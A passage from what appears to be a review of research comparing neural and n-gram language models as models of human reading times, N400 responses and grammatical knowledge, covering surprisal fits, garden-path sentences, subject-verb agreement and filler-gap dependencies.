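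The grammar was the worst of the three models at predicting the story, with a perplexity of 12.9, against 9.5 for the network and 7.7 for the trigram model, so its fit to the brain data did not come from more accurate information about which categories follow which. Brennan and Hale infer that it fitted the data because it was closer to the representations that listeners use. This is reasonable, but the nature of the effect is uncertain. In 2018 Hale and colleagues had analysed the same recordings with a recurrent neural network grammar, which *Modeling Human Sentence Processing with Left-Corner Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (2021) describes as a recurrent network that explicitly models hierarchical structure. They used surprisal over words instead of categories, and found a voltage change of the opposite sign at about the same time.

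Brennan and Hale's result also gives little support to the claim that ordinary recurrent networks have learned abstract grammar. The simple network's surprisal correlated at 0.84 with the trigram model's, and it added nothing significant to a regression that already included the trigram model. If listeners were using hierarchical structure, this network had apparently not learned it, or at least not in a form that helped. Brennan and Hale point out that networks with memory gates, such as LSTMs, might do better.

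### When sensitivity to grammar makes the fit worse

Michaelov and Bergen (2020), in *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?*, did test LSTMs, but used the sentences from eleven published N400 experiments instead of averaging over ordinary text. They ran the sentences through two networks, one trained on 90 million words and the other on about a billion. For each experiment, they checked whether the changes to the sentences that affected the N400 also affected surprisal.

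The networks' surprisal often followed the same pattern as the N400, especially when the experiments varied meaning. After "The boat sailed down the river and", both networks gave "sank" a lower surprisal than "coughed", and people's N400 was also smaller for "sank". In "The student is going to the library to borrow a …", people had the smallest N400 for "book", a larger one for the related word "page", and the largest for "sofa" and "hook", which did not differ from each other. Both networks' surprisal showed the same pattern.

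The mismatches went in two directions. The networks missed an effect of words like "few" and "rarely". People's N400 is smaller for "defendants" than for "sheriffs" after "prosecutors accuse", but "few" or "rarely" reduces the advantage of the more typical word. The networks' surprisal did not change in this way. With errors of grammar, however, the networks' surprisal often rose when the N400 did not. One experiment included these two sentences:

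- The bystanders had been witnessing the crime.
- The murder had been witnessing by the three bystanders.

One faulty sentence had "witnessing" where it should have had "witnessed". The N400 for "witnessing" was not significantly larger in that sentence than in the correct one, presumably because murders and witnesses are closely associated. But both networks gave "witnessing" a much higher surprisal in the faulty sentence. Michaelov and Bergen conclude that a better model of the N400 would need a shallower kind of semantic processing that doesn't depend on syntax.

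They did not test n-gram models, but a trigram model would predict "witnessing" from "had been" alone, so its surprisal would be identical in the two sentences. It would match the N400 better than either LSTM on this pair because it has no information about the subject. A network's sensitivity to the relation between subject and verb lowers its fit here.

People do seem to notice such errors. Frank and colleagues mention a different response, at the left front of the head, that appears when a verb disagrees in number with its subject. A model's fit therefore depends partly on which human response the researchers choose, and the choice can favour models with more grammar or models with less.

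### Resemblance to a shallow reader

Reading times may have a similar bias. Michaelov and Levy calculated n-gram surprisal from collections of up to trillions of words and compared it with eye movements on 2,449 words of natural text. Word frequency and bigram surprisal had the highest correlations with reading times. The correlation was lower for trigram surprisal and kept falling as the context grew to four words. These simple correlations don't control for word length, and frequent words tend to be short, so they probably exaggerate the influence of frequency. Even so, they provide no evidence that a longer context improves a model's fit to reading times.

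Michaelov and Levy propose that readers' eyes move on before the brain has fully processed the context. Readers spend less than 250 milliseconds on an average word during the first pass, and part of that time goes into preparing the next eye movement. By their estimate, readers begin preparing to leave a word no more than about 450 milliseconds after first looking at the previous word. The N400, a brain response to that previous word, is still under way then, and later responses, which may reflect fitting that word into the sentence, have not begun. At least some of the expectations that affect reading times must therefore come from an incomplete analysis of the context, and the identity of the last word or two is the easiest information to use.

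In *Language Models Explain Word Reading Times Better Than Empirical Predictability*, Hofmann, Remus and colleagues (2022) found that a trigram model and a recurrent network both predicted how long people looked at a word in English and German sentences. The trigram model best captured the lingering effect of the previous word, while the recurrent network better captured early processing of the next one. The two models seem to describe different parts of reading, so it is hard to say that either fits human reading better overall.

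Fit to human reading measures how closely a network resembles readers, including their shortcuts and mistakes. Suppose readers slow down slightly at "are" in "the keys to the cabinet are" because "cabinet" is singular. A network that follows the rule that verbs agree with the most recent noun gives "are" a high surprisal and so predicts the delay. If further training replaced that rule with the hierarchical one, under which the verb agrees with "keys", the network's grammar would improve but its fit on this word would get worse.

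Michaelov and Levy leave open the possibility that distant context sometimes matters. They argue that ordinary text is easy to follow, so it contains few places where a reader needs structure badly enough for the effect to be noticeable. An average over such text can therefore hide the cases that matter for the argument about grammar.

*STRUCTURALCOST* (2026) provides reading times for sentences in which zero, four or nine words come between the subject and its verb. Over all words, surprisal from neural language models correlated with reading times at just over 0.5. At verbs four words away from their subjects, the correlation fell to between 0.31 and 0.39. For n-gram models, it fell to about 0.15, with a margin of error that included zero. Once the analysis controlled for the usual factors, n-gram surprisal did not improve predictions of reading times at these verbs, but neural surprisal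 clearly did.

This is much better evidence than an average over a whole text, because it shows a neural advantage at a point where the subject lies outside the n-gram window. Associations between distant words might still explain some of that advantage, but a further result is harder to explain that way. With the number of intervening words held constant, the neural models' surprisal at the verb was lowest after a prepositional phrase ("the guard near the old door"), higher after a clause like "the guard that saw the thief", and highest after one like "the guard that the thief saw". *STRUCTURALCOST* interprets this as sensitivity to hierarchical structure. It could also mean that the models are less certain after rarer sequences of categories, and the ranking of the three constructions is not enough to show which explanation is right.

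A stricter test fixes the relation between surprisal and reading time in advance. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* uses ordinary sentences to estimate how many milliseconds each unit of surprisal adds to reading time, then uses that estimate to predict the delay in garden-path sentences, which initially mislead readers about their structure. In "When the guard opened the door creaked", for example, most people first read "the door" as what the guard opened and have to revise this at "creaked". A comma after "opened" removes the problem. If surprisal fully explained reading difficulty, the difference in surprisal between the two versions would predict the difference in reading time. The predicted delay is usually too small, even for models that fit ordinary text well.

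Even success on all these tests would not show how a model arrives at its predictions. The regression receives only surprisal values, so two models that produce the same values fit equally well, however they compute them. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, compared transformers with people's guesses about the last word of a sentence. The final probabilities from two of the models, GPT-2 and Pythia, had a correlation of 0.92. But when the researchers read out provisional predictions from each successive layer, the probability of people's answers rose gradually in Pythia and changed sharply at the last step in GPT-2. This difference shows that similar predictions, and so similar fits, can come from quite different internal processes, though neither pattern reveals whether a model uses phrases.

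## What happens to the fit as language models improve

Comparing one network with one n-gram model shows little about why either fits reading times, so it helps to compare many models of different quality. If networks fit reading times because they have learned grammar, the fit should keep improving as they learn more of it. For a few years, better language models did seem to fit reading times better.

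### Better prediction, better fit

Goodkind and Bicknell (2018), in *Predictive power of word surprisal for reading times is a linear function*, compared seven models. They trained four n-gram models and a small LSTM on about 800 million words of news text. The other two models averaged the probabilities from the LSTM and the 5-gram model, one with equal weights and the other with 71% of the weight on the LSTM, which produced the lowest perplexity.

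Goodkind and Bicknell used 289,726 first-pass reading times from the Dundee corpus. Their regressions already included the length and frequency of each word and of the word before it. They measured fit as the gain in log probability from adding surprisal, which is half the reduction in deviance. In one analysis, they assumed that each extra bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading time, and in the other they allowed the relation to curve.

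| Model | Perplexity | Fit, straight line | Fit, curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram | 291 | 151 | 166 |
| Trigram | 191 | 218 | 241 |
| 4-gram | 172 | 224 | 246 |
| 5-gram | 169 | 228 | 250 |
| LSTM | 113 | 231 | 284 |
| Equal mixture | 76 | 280 | 294 |
| Best mixture | 73 | 284 | 297 |

Fit rose every time perplexity fell. Perplexity accounted for 94% of the variation in fit in the first analysis and 98% in the second.

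This encouraged people to connect premise 1 with grammar. The LSTM can use words outside an n-gram window, as can a reader who keeps track of subjects and clauses. If lower perplexity always improves the fit, then whatever a network learns in order to predict text, including grammar, seems to make it more like a human reader. Goodkind and Bicknell more cautiously suggested that reading times might depend on information from distant words, even if not on hierarchical structure.

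The individual results support even this less clearly than the overall trend does. The LSTM's perplexity was a third lower than the 5-gram model's, but its fit in the straight-line analysis was only 3 points better. Combining the LSTM with the 5-gram model improved the fit by another 53 points. The local word counts evidently contained information useful for predicting reading times that this LSTM, with only 50 units, had not learned.

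Perplexity is also a poor measure of grammar. Suppose a network with a perplexity of 100 learns an agreement rule that lowers surprisal by one bit on one word in fifty. Its average surprisal falls by 0.02 bits, and its perplexity falls to about 98.6. If it instead learns which words suit an article's topic, and this lowers surprisal by 0.2 bits on every second word, its perplexity falls to about 93.3. A large improvement in perplexity could therefore come mostly from learning unrelated to grammar.

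### Grammar scores and reading times

In *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models* (2020), Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues measured grammar separately. They trained more than two dozen models on newspaper collections of four sizes, from 40,000 to two million sentences. The models were 5-gram models, LSTMs, transformers with the GPT-2 design, and recurrent neural network grammars, which learn from sentences that linguists have analysed into phrases.

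The researchers ran each model on 34 grammatical tests, each with 20 to 30 items. To get an agreement item right, a model had to assign "is" a higher probability than "are" after a singular subject and do the reverse after the matching plural one, so a general bias toward one verb form did not help. A model's grammar score was its average accuracy, with chance at about 25%. The researchers then measured how well each model's surprisal fitted three sets of reading times, one from the Dundee corpus and two from self-paced reading, in which people press a key to reveal each word.

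As before, models with lower perplexity generally fitted reading times better. To test whether grammar made a further difference, the researchers calculated how far each model's grammar score was above or below what its perplexity would predict, and did the same for its fit. If grammar helped, models with better grammar scores than predicted should also have fitted reading times better than predicted, but they did not on any of the three sets of reading times. One set came from the Natural Stories corpus, whose stories were written to include rare and difficult constructions, so a lack of complicated sentences is unlikely to fully explain the result.

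With so few models, the analysis could have missed a weak relation. Controlling for perplexity may also hide some of grammar's influence, since a model that learns grammar will predict text slightly better. But in this set, grammar scores depended more on model type than on perplexity. The best LSTM scored below the worst recurrent neural network grammar. If grammar mattered much for the fit, the recurrent neural network grammars should have fitted better than other models of similar perplexity. Instead, n-gram models and transformers generally fitted better than both these grammars and the LSTMs at a given perplexity, especially on eye movements.

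The n-gram results complicate premise 1. On the Dundee corpus, the 5-gram models trained on the two smaller collections fit reading times better on average than the neural models did, despite having about twice the perplexity. Whether a neural model beats an n-gram model on reading times can therefore depend on how much text the models were trained on and whose reading times are used.

### When better models fit worse

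All these models were small by later standards. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 existing transformers from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. Within each family, the larger models predicted text better but fitted reading times worse. The smallest model in each family had the best fit on both the Dundee corpus and Natural Stories.

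To find out why, Oh and Schuler looked at the words whose reading times the larger models predicted particularly badly. These were mostly nouns and adjectives, especially names. A large model assigns "Presley" very low surprisal after "Elvis", but people tend to take longer to read names than ordinary nouns. For the groups of words with the worst predictions, the largest models' average surprisal was typically more than two bits below that of the smallest. Because of these low values, the regression gave each bit of surprisal more weight, so it overestimated reading times for some other words, such as "would" and "could", whose surprisal differed less between large and small models.

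In a follow-up, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh and Schuler (2023) traced the change through training. They used eight models from Pythia, a family of transformers whose developers saved copies at many points during training. All eight learned from the same text in the same order, in steps of about 2.1 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For most of the models, the fit peaked after about 1,000 steps, or two billion tokens. Model size made no consistent difference at that point. By the end of training, after about 300 billion tokens, every increase in size made the fit worse.

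When Oh and Schuler trained a series of smaller transformers on the same text, the smallest also did badly, never fitting as well as slightly larger ones. A model apparently needs some capacity to learn what human readers expect, but with enough capacity and text it goes on to learn much more than they know.

This explains why the earlier studies found only improvement. Goodkind and Bicknell used 800 million words, and Wilcox and colleagues' largest collection had 42 million tokens, so none of their models had reached the peak. The two billion figure is approximate, however. Oh and Schuler left word frequency out of their regressions and acknowledge that including it might move the peak.

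They conjecture that early in training, models learn facts that readers also use, such as which nouns suit which verbs, and that later they become "superhuman" at predicting nouns and adjectives. If so, neither the early improvement in fit nor the later decline depends much on agreement or phrase structure. The improvement could come from word associations, and the decline from knowledge of names and rare words.

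The decline in fit is also poor evidence that the models lack abstract grammar. Oh and Schuler (2022) wrote that their findings, together with others, suggest that neural models "do not make abstract, linguistic generalizations like people do". Some of the errors did involve structure, since the larger OPT models increasingly underestimated reading times at words that completed long-distance grammatical links. But most of the decline came from particular types of word, and a model that predicts "Presley" more strongly than human readers do could still handle grammatical agreement perfectly.

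*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) points out that large models may remember far more than people do, both of their training text and of the current passage. Its title suggests that researchers should limit these abilities. But the paper rejects n-gram models as "too impoverished" for modelling human prediction, because people use a longer context and n-gram models generalise poorly to unseen contexts.

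### Resemblance to n-gram models

Michaelov and Levy propose that a transformer fits reading times best when its predictions most resemble those of a simple n-gram model, and that the fit gets worse as the transformer learns to use more of the context.

If readers' eyes respond mainly to word frequencies and word pairs, then better estimates of these should never make an n-gram model's fit worse, however much text they come from. Michaelov and Levy took counts from six collections, OpenWebText, C4, the Pile, Dolma, DCLM and OLMo-Mix, which range from tens of billions to trillions of tokens. They used reading times from the Provo corpus, for which 470 people read 55 short passages.

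As predicted, larger collections did not lower the correlations for word frequency and bigram surprisal, and if anything raised them slightly. They tended to lower the correlation for surprisal based on three to five words. C4 did better than its size would suggest, perhaps because its pages come from the whole web rather than a selection of "high-quality" text.

These results seem to contradict those of Goodkind and Bicknell, whose trigram model fitted much better than their bigram model and whose 5-gram model did better still. Michaelov and Levy suggest that corpus size explains the difference, because earlier studies used only about a billion tokens. The controls may also matter, because Goodkind and Bicknell's regressions accounted for length and frequency, unlike the simple correlations.

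Michaelov and Levy also backed off to shorter sequences more crudely, which may have made their longer n-grams less accurate. But a shortage of examples can't fully explain the pattern. If it did, more text should have raised the correlation for longer n-grams, but adding text tended to lower it.

In the next experiment, Michaelov and Levy calculated two correlations for each saved copy of each Pythia model, one between its surprisal and n-gram surprisal and one between its surprisal and reading times. They then measured how closely these correlations rose and fell together over training. A value of 1 would mean that a copy's match to reading times improved in exact proportion to its resemblance to the n-gram model.

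They repeated this with two other families of transformers, Open GPT-2 and Gemstone, and with a second set of readers. The Ghent Eye-Tracking Corpus (GECO), which records 14 people reading a novel, provided reading times for 43,251 words. The table gives the results for first-pass time.

| Models | Reading data | Word frequency | Bigram | Trigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Provo | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
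| Pythia | GECO | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Open GPT-2 | Provo | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Open GPT-2 | GECO | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemstone | Provo | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Gemstone | GECO | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Resemblance to the bigram model tracked the fit most closely in every row. For the first fixation on a word and the total time spent on it, the trigram model usually did slightly better. In Pythia, the fit peaked after about 1,000 training steps. Oh and Schuler had found the best fit at the same point, and Michaelov, Levy and Bergen had earlier found the closest resemblance to bigram and trigram models there.

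Values this close to 1 are less conclusive than they look, because any two properties that rise early in training and fall later will be highly correlated. If models learn which nouns suit which verbs at about the same stage as they learn word pairs, their knowledge of nouns and verbs could be responsible for the fit. Earlier experiments that changed the models directly give Michaelov and Levy better evidence. Shortening a model's context, reducing its memory or making it favour recent words often improved its fit to reading times. These changes would hardly help if the fit depended on keeping track of distant subjects.

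At their best, the neural models still correlated slightly better with reading times than the n-gram models did, so premise 1 is narrowly true on these data. Michaelov and Levy suggest two possible explanations, neither of which involves grammar. The networks may have learned a better way of smoothing rare sequences, or they may also capture relations of meaning between words.

Michaelov and Levy limit their claim to reading times on ordinary text. They note that more powerful models still predict some other measures better than weaker models do, even where they predict reading times worse.

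Reading times may also miss some effects of structure on where the eyes move. *Structure leads and dominates comprehension in naturalistic reading* (Wang, Wu and Li, 2025) used recordings of 12 people reading sentences from film reviews. It measured each word's depth, the number of grammatical links between the word and the root of the sentence, which is usually the main verb. In "The girl lived in the house", "lived" has depth 0, "girl" and "house" have depth 1, and the other words are deeper.

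Readers' eyes moved directly between words of depth 0 or 1 more often than the printed order would predict. The depth of a sentence also predicted departures from word-by-word reading better than GPT-2 surprisal did. Wang and colleagues conclude that structure guides reading more strongly than statistics. However, readers often skip short words like "in" and "the", and this alone would take their eyes straight from "lived" to "house". Some of the apparent effect of structure may therefore be due to word length.

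### Sentences that mislead readers

Chen, Oralova and colleagues (2026), in *Text difficulty modulates the surprisal effect in self-paced reading*, compared easy and difficult newspaper passages with the same average surprisal. Surprisal had a larger effect on reading times in the difficult passages, whether it was computed by an n-gram model, either of two kinds of grammar-based model, or a transformer. General difficulty therefore makes readers more sensitive to surprisal of every kind, rather than giving models with more grammar an advantage. A better test of structure uses sentences that differ only in how the reader has to group the words.

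van Schijndel and Linzen (2021), in *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*, used three types of garden-path sentence:

- "The employees understood the contract would be changed." Adding "that" after "understood" removes the ambiguity.
- "Even though the girl phoned the instructor was very upset." A comma after "phoned" removes it.
- "The experienced soldiers warned about the dangers conducted the midnight raid." Adding "who were" before "warned" removes it.

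In self-paced reading, people were slower by an average of 15, 28 and 22 milliseconds respectively at the words that revealed the correct structure. Van Schijndel and Linzen used two LSTMs to predict these delays, one trained on 80 million words of Wikipedia and one on soap opera dialogue. They included the second because Wikipedia's long sentences might have made complicated structures too predictable.

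In ordinary sentences, each bit of surprisal added about 2 milliseconds of reading time, including its effect on the next few words. To account for a delay of 28 milliseconds, the surprisal of "was" would have to be 14 bits higher without the comma than with it, which would make the word about 16,000 times less probable. Both networks gave the unexpected words a higher surprisal overall, but the predicted delays were much too small for all three types.

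A different conversion rate could not have solved the problem, because people had more trouble with "phoned the instructor" than with "understood the contract", whereas the networks predicted slightly more trouble with the second. An inability to produce high surprisals does not explain the problem either, since the networks fairly often assigned more than 18 bits to words in ordinary sentences.

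Van Schijndel and Linzen took the Wikipedia network's predictions just before the critical verb and added up the probabilities for each part of speech. When there was a comma after "phoned", the network predicted a verb next. Without the comma, it predicted a preposition or a punctuation mark, as if the girl had phoned the instructor. Its predictions changed in the right way, even though it badly underestimated the delay. A poor fit is therefore not evidence that a network has failed to learn the relevant structure.

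Perhaps people are more sensitive to grammar than a network is. Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022) tested this in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* by calculating a separate surprisal for grammar. They trained LSTMs to predict words and also to assign each word a label for how it combines with its neighbours. "Gathered", for example, has one label in "the squirrels gathered near the tree" and another in "the squirrels gathered a few acorns". "Microbes" is an unexpected word after "the newfound", but its grammatical surprisal is low because a noun is expected there. Giving grammatical surprisal its own weight increased the predicted delays, but they were still about ten times too small.

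In self-paced reading, people cannot go back to earlier words, so a delay may combine several kinds of difficulty. Timkey, Huang and colleagues separated these by tracking the eyes of 368 people in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (2026). The participants read garden-path sentences of the same three types, such as "Because the suspect changed the file deserves further investigation", as well as other difficult constructions and 40 ordinary sentences.

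The researchers compared these readers with 409 sets of surprisal estimates. Most came from LSTMs and transformers, but some came from Mamba models, recurrent neural network grammars and models designed to forget some of the context. As in the 2021 study, the researchers used ordinary sentences to estimate the relation between surprisal and reading behaviour.

Forward reading time includes only the occasions when the eyes left a word and continued to the right. The researchers analysed the other occasions separately, along with how often they occurred. Each figure in the table is the difference between the misleading sentence and its clear counterpart, averaged over the three garden-path types. The predictions come from whichever model was closest to the readers' results.

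| Measure | Readers, critical verb | Model | Readers, next word | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reading time | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| How often the eyes went back | +92% | +8% | +102% | +21% |
| Time including rereading, when the eyes went back | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal accounts for most of the extra forward reading time, given the wide margins of error. The true delay at the verb could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 27 milliseconds. The one clear exception was sentences like "The suspect sent the file deserves further investigation", where readers spent an extra 33 milliseconds on the word after the verb, while GPT-2's surprisal predicted only 11.

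However, no model came close to predicting how often people went back to reread or how long they spent rereading. Changing the conversion from surprisal to time would not help, because words with the same surprisal had very different effects. For words with a GPT-2 surprisal between 12 and 15 bits, people who went back spent an average of about 800 milliseconds rereading in ordinary sentences and about 1,840 in garden-path sentences. Timkey and colleagues suggest that surprisal reflects how easily people recognise a word or fit it into the sentence when all goes well, while rereading reflects the work of repairing a wrong analysis.

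The grammar-based models did not solve this problem, although they represent phrases explicitly and could track up to 1,000 analyses of a sentence at once. Their predictions were about as large as the other models'. The failure to predict rereading is therefore weak evidence that the LSTMs lack grammar, because models that certainly have some grammar fail in much the same way. Larger transformers with more training again did worse, predicting smaller garden-path effects than the smaller transformers did.

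The success with forward reading is more useful for premise 1. The two words before "deserves" are "the file" with or without a comma after "changed", so a trigram model must give "deserves" the same surprisal in both versions. The same is true of the other two sentence types. The networks predict a difference where a trigram model cannot, and the difference is about the right size.

It also shows that the last two words do not always give enough information to explain how long people look at a word before moving on, which is compatible with Michaelov and Levy's claim about ordinary text. But the comparison leaves out every time readers went back, which was probably when the sentence had misled them most.

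The networks could also succeed without hierarchical structure. A verb often follows the sequence "comma, article, noun" and rarely follows "verb, article, noun". A model that tracked only the categories of the last few words could learn this pattern, and it would also assign "deserves" a lower probability when the comma is missing.

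## Surprisal differences on controlled grammatical contrasts

In the reading studies, neural models had their clearest advantage over n-gram models on sentences researchers designed, such as ones with subjects far from their verbs or with misleading structure. The test of Premise 2 also uses designed sentences, but it compares surprisal with a rule of English, so it requires no readers.

Average surprisal on ordinary text is a poor test of grammar because the sentences that test it are rare. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, cite a study by Tran and colleagues in which a transformer had slightly better perplexity than an LSTM but made three times as many errors on difficult cases of agreement.

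### Agreement with attractors

Linzen and colleagues collected about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia and used 9% of them to train a small LSTM. It read each sentence up to the verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong 0.83% of the time, about a fifth as often as a network they gave only the common nouns.

The difference was much larger when the last noun before the verb was an attractor. The full network was wrong in 6.5% of these sentences when the subject was singular and 5.4% when it was plural, while the common-noun network did little better than guessing. Always agreeing with the most recent noun would give the wrong verb form in every one of these sentences.

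Errors increased with each attractor. "The roses in the vase by the door are red" has two, "vase" and "door". With four, the full network was wrong 17.6% of the time, while the error rate of the noun-only networks reached 84%. Distance alone hardly mattered. When there were no nouns between subject and verb, the network did almost as well with 15 words separating them as with none.

The type of phrase mattered more. With one attractor, the error rate was 3.2% without a relative clause, 9.9% after a clause like "that this article lists here", and 25% after a clause without "that", as in "The landmarks this article lists here are". The network evidently relied on small words such as "that" to detect a clause. Without them, it did only slightly better than always predicting a singular verb, which would be wrong 32% of the time. It also predicted a plural verb after "The ship that the player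 drives", which contains no plural noun, possibly because "drives" can also be a plural noun.

This network was trained on examples labelled "singular" or "plural", and a language model never receives such labels. Linzen and colleagues therefore trained an LSTM of the same size to predict the next word, and checked whether it gave the correct form of each verb a higher probability than the incorrect one. This language model was wrong 6.78% of the time, about eight times as often as the network trained on agreement and more often than the one that received only nouns. On the hardest sentences it did worse than chance. It was wrong in 32.6% of sentences with one attractor, and a much larger LSTM from Google, with about a billion parameters and a billion words of training text, was wrong in 28.5% of the same sentences.

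Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words does not give a network enough information to learn agreement, but later work overturned this. In 2018, Gulordava and colleagues trained a better LSTM that learned agreement from word prediction alone and could apply it in nonsense sentences, as Arehalli and Linzen (2024) describe in *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints*.

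### Sentences built from templates

Marvin and Linzen used templates to generate about 350,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, because difficult sentences are scarce even in Wikipedia and natural sentences often contain clues from meaning. They trained a 5-gram model and an LSTM on the same 90 million words of Wikipedia. A second LSTM also learned to label each word for how it combines with its neighbours. A model passed a pair if it gave the whole grammatical sentence a higher probability than the other. People saw both sentences and chose the more acceptable one.

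The table gives the percentage of correct choices on some of the tests. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Example | 5-gram | LSTM | LSTM with labels | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The author laughs/*laugh. | 79 | 94 | 100 | 96 |
| Second of two subjects | The bankers knew the officer smiles/*smile. | 79 | 99 | 93 | 93 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents smiles/*smile. | 50 | 57 | 69 | 85 |
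| Across a relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims/*swim. | 50 | 50 | 57 | 85 |
| Inside a relative clause | The farmer that the parents love/*loves swims. | 50 | 84 | 89 | 78 |
| Simple reflexive | The senators embarrassed themselves/*herself. | 50 | 83 | 86 | 96 |

The 5-gram model scored at chance on most tests. It did better on the first two because the subject is next to the verb. But some of the noun-verb pairs never occurred in its training text, and for those it chose whichever verb form was more common. The LSTM's higher score on the same sentences suggests that it had learned something about singular and plural nouns in general.

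Premise 2 is therefore true of this LSTM on several tests, but its successes and failures do not look like the results of a hierarchical rule. The LSTM did well when the subject was the noun nearest the verb and was close to chance when it wasn't. A rule that matches the verb to the most recent noun would produce similar results. It would choose the right verb in half of the harder sentences, because in those the subject and the nearest noun have the same number.

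Agreement with the nearer noun doesn't quite fit the results either. For verbs after a relative clause, that rule predicts perfect scores when both nouns are singular or both plural, and zero otherwise. The LSTM scored 83% with two singular nouns but only 50% with two plural ones. It scored 51% when only the subject was singular and 18% when only the subject was plural. It seems to have combined attraction to the nearer noun with a general preference for singular verbs. Its accuracy on simple agreement also varied by verb, from 100% for "is" and "are" to 60% for "swims", which Marvin and Linzen say would not happen if its grammar were fully abstract.

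Whole-sentence scores can understate what a network has learned. When Marvin and Linzen examined sentences with relative clauses word by word, the LSTM typically gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one, even though it did poorly on the whole sentences.

### Whether the errors resemble people's

People also make agreement errors, so researchers can check whether networks make the same ones. Arehalli and Linzen compared LSTMs and GPT-2 with the results of six experiments on people. In some of these, people completed openings such as "The key to the cabinets". To simulate this, the researchers took the probabilities of "is" and "are" and ignored all other words. If "is" has a probability of 0.03 and "are" 0.01, the simulated error rate is 25%.

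Like people, the LSTMs made more errors when a plural attractor followed a singular subject than in the reverse case. But when there was an attractor, the LSTMs' error rate was often above 50%, while people's stayed below 15%.

The most informative experiment used openings with two possible attractors, such as "The threat to the presidents of the company". Here "company" is closer to the verb in word order, but "presidents" is closer in the structure because "of the company" is part of the phrase about the presidents. The structurally closer noun causes more errors in people. The LSTMs showed the opposite pattern, and training them on grammatical labels did not change it. Arehalli and Linzen take this as a sign that the LSTMs rely on word order rather than hierarchical structure. GPT-2 followed the human pattern, with error rates between about 2% and 9%, similar to people's.

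However, GPT-2 differed from people in some ways. People make more errors when an attractor is in a prepositional phrase than when it is in a relative clause, but neither GPT-2 nor the LSTMs showed this difference. When people read, an attractor can make an ungrammatical sentence seem acceptable without making a grammatical one seem wrong. The LSTMs reproduced this imbalance, but GPT-2 did not.

Some human agreement errors have little to do with phrase structure. People say "are" more often after "the gang on the motorcycles" than after "the gang near the motorcycles", presumably because they picture each member on a separate motorcycle. None of the models showed this difference. A model could have a perfect agreement rule without showing it, so a mismatch with people is evidence against learned grammar only when the human pattern depends on structure, as in the experiment with two attractors.

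### Fillers and gaps

Marvin and Linzen also tested words such as "ever", which usually need a negative word earlier in the sentence. "No students have ever lived here" is grammatical and "Most students have ever lived here" is not. The 5-gram model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability only 6% of the time, and the LSTM 40%. These scores are weak evidence about grammar, because the sentences also differ in their first word, and "most students" is presumably the more common phrase. In a version with longer sentences, the frequencies happened to favour the right answer and the 5-gram model scored 60%.

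The four-sentence design for filler-gap dependencies avoids this problem. As an invented example, suppose two networks assign the following total surprisals, in bits, to the words after "devoured" in "I know that/what the lion devoured (the gazelle) yesterday".

| | after "that" | after "what" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, "the gazelle yesterday" | 18 | 21 | +3 |
| Network A, "yesterday" | 15 | 10 | −5 |
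| Network B, "the gazelle yesterday" | 18 | 13 | −5 |
| Network B, "yesterday" | 15 | 10 | −5 |

For each network, the score, which statisticians call an interaction, is the upper change minus the lower one:

Network A: 3 − (−5) = 8 bits

Network B: −5 − (−5) = 0 bits

Both networks show the same five-bit drop between the two sentences without an object, so a researcher who compared only those might conclude that both had learned the rule. In network A, "what" makes a missing object more expected and a present one less expected. In network B, it makes the end of the sentence easier to predict whether or not the object is missing. The words are identical within each row, so the length and rarity of "the gazelle" cannot affect the result. The verb has to require an object, because "I know that the lion ate yesterday" is grammatical.

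A score of 8 could also come from changes of 0 and −8, which would mean that "what" helped the model predict the gap but did not make the object more surprising. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy therefore reported both changes in their 2021 study. They expected the first change to be smaller, because "I know what the lion devoured the gazelle" can still become grammatical if the next word is "with".

In the original 2018 study, Wilcox and colleagues tested Gulordava's LSTM and the Google network that had done badly on agreement. Both had clearly positive scores whether the missing phrase was a subject, an object or the object of a preposition. A 5-gram model scored exactly zero. Making the subject up to 12 words longer had no consistent effect on the LSTMs. Their scores fell if the sentence already had a gap, as in "I know what devoured at sunrise", so they had also learned that one "what" normally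 goes with one gap.

A linear rule could explain all this: after "what" or "who", expect a noun phrase to be missing somewhere later. To test it, Wilcox, Futrell and Levy used pairs like this one, in which underscores mark the gap:

- The news that the editor knows who the singer upset __ with her remarks upset the guests at the party.
- *The news that the editor knows who the singer upset the guests with her remarks upset __ at the party.

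"Who" comes before the gap in both sentences, but in the second the gap is outside the clause that "who" introduces. For both LSTMs, GPT-2, and GPT-3, the effect of "who" was significantly weaker in the second sentence, or reversed. The 5-gram model showed no difference.

The second gap is also further from "who", so the researchers tested distance separately, with sentences such as "I know who the cook said the nurse thought the guard believed the queen insulted at dinner". The effect of "who" weakened as they added clauses but remained significant in all four networks. A direct comparison showed that structure had an effect beyond that of distance for the LSTMs and GPT-2, but not for GPT-3. Such sentences must have been rare in the networks' training data, since only nine of about 100,000 sentences in a collection of speech to children had four layers of clauses.

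A rule that predicts a gap after the first verb following "who" would handle the sentences about the singer but fail on the one about the queen, where several verbs come before the gap. Someone could patch the rule to skip verbs like "believed", which introduce another clause. So these results do not rule out every linear rule, but any rule that fits them has to do much of what identifying clauses requires. The results are much better evidence for hierarchical structure than the agreement scores are.

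### Islands

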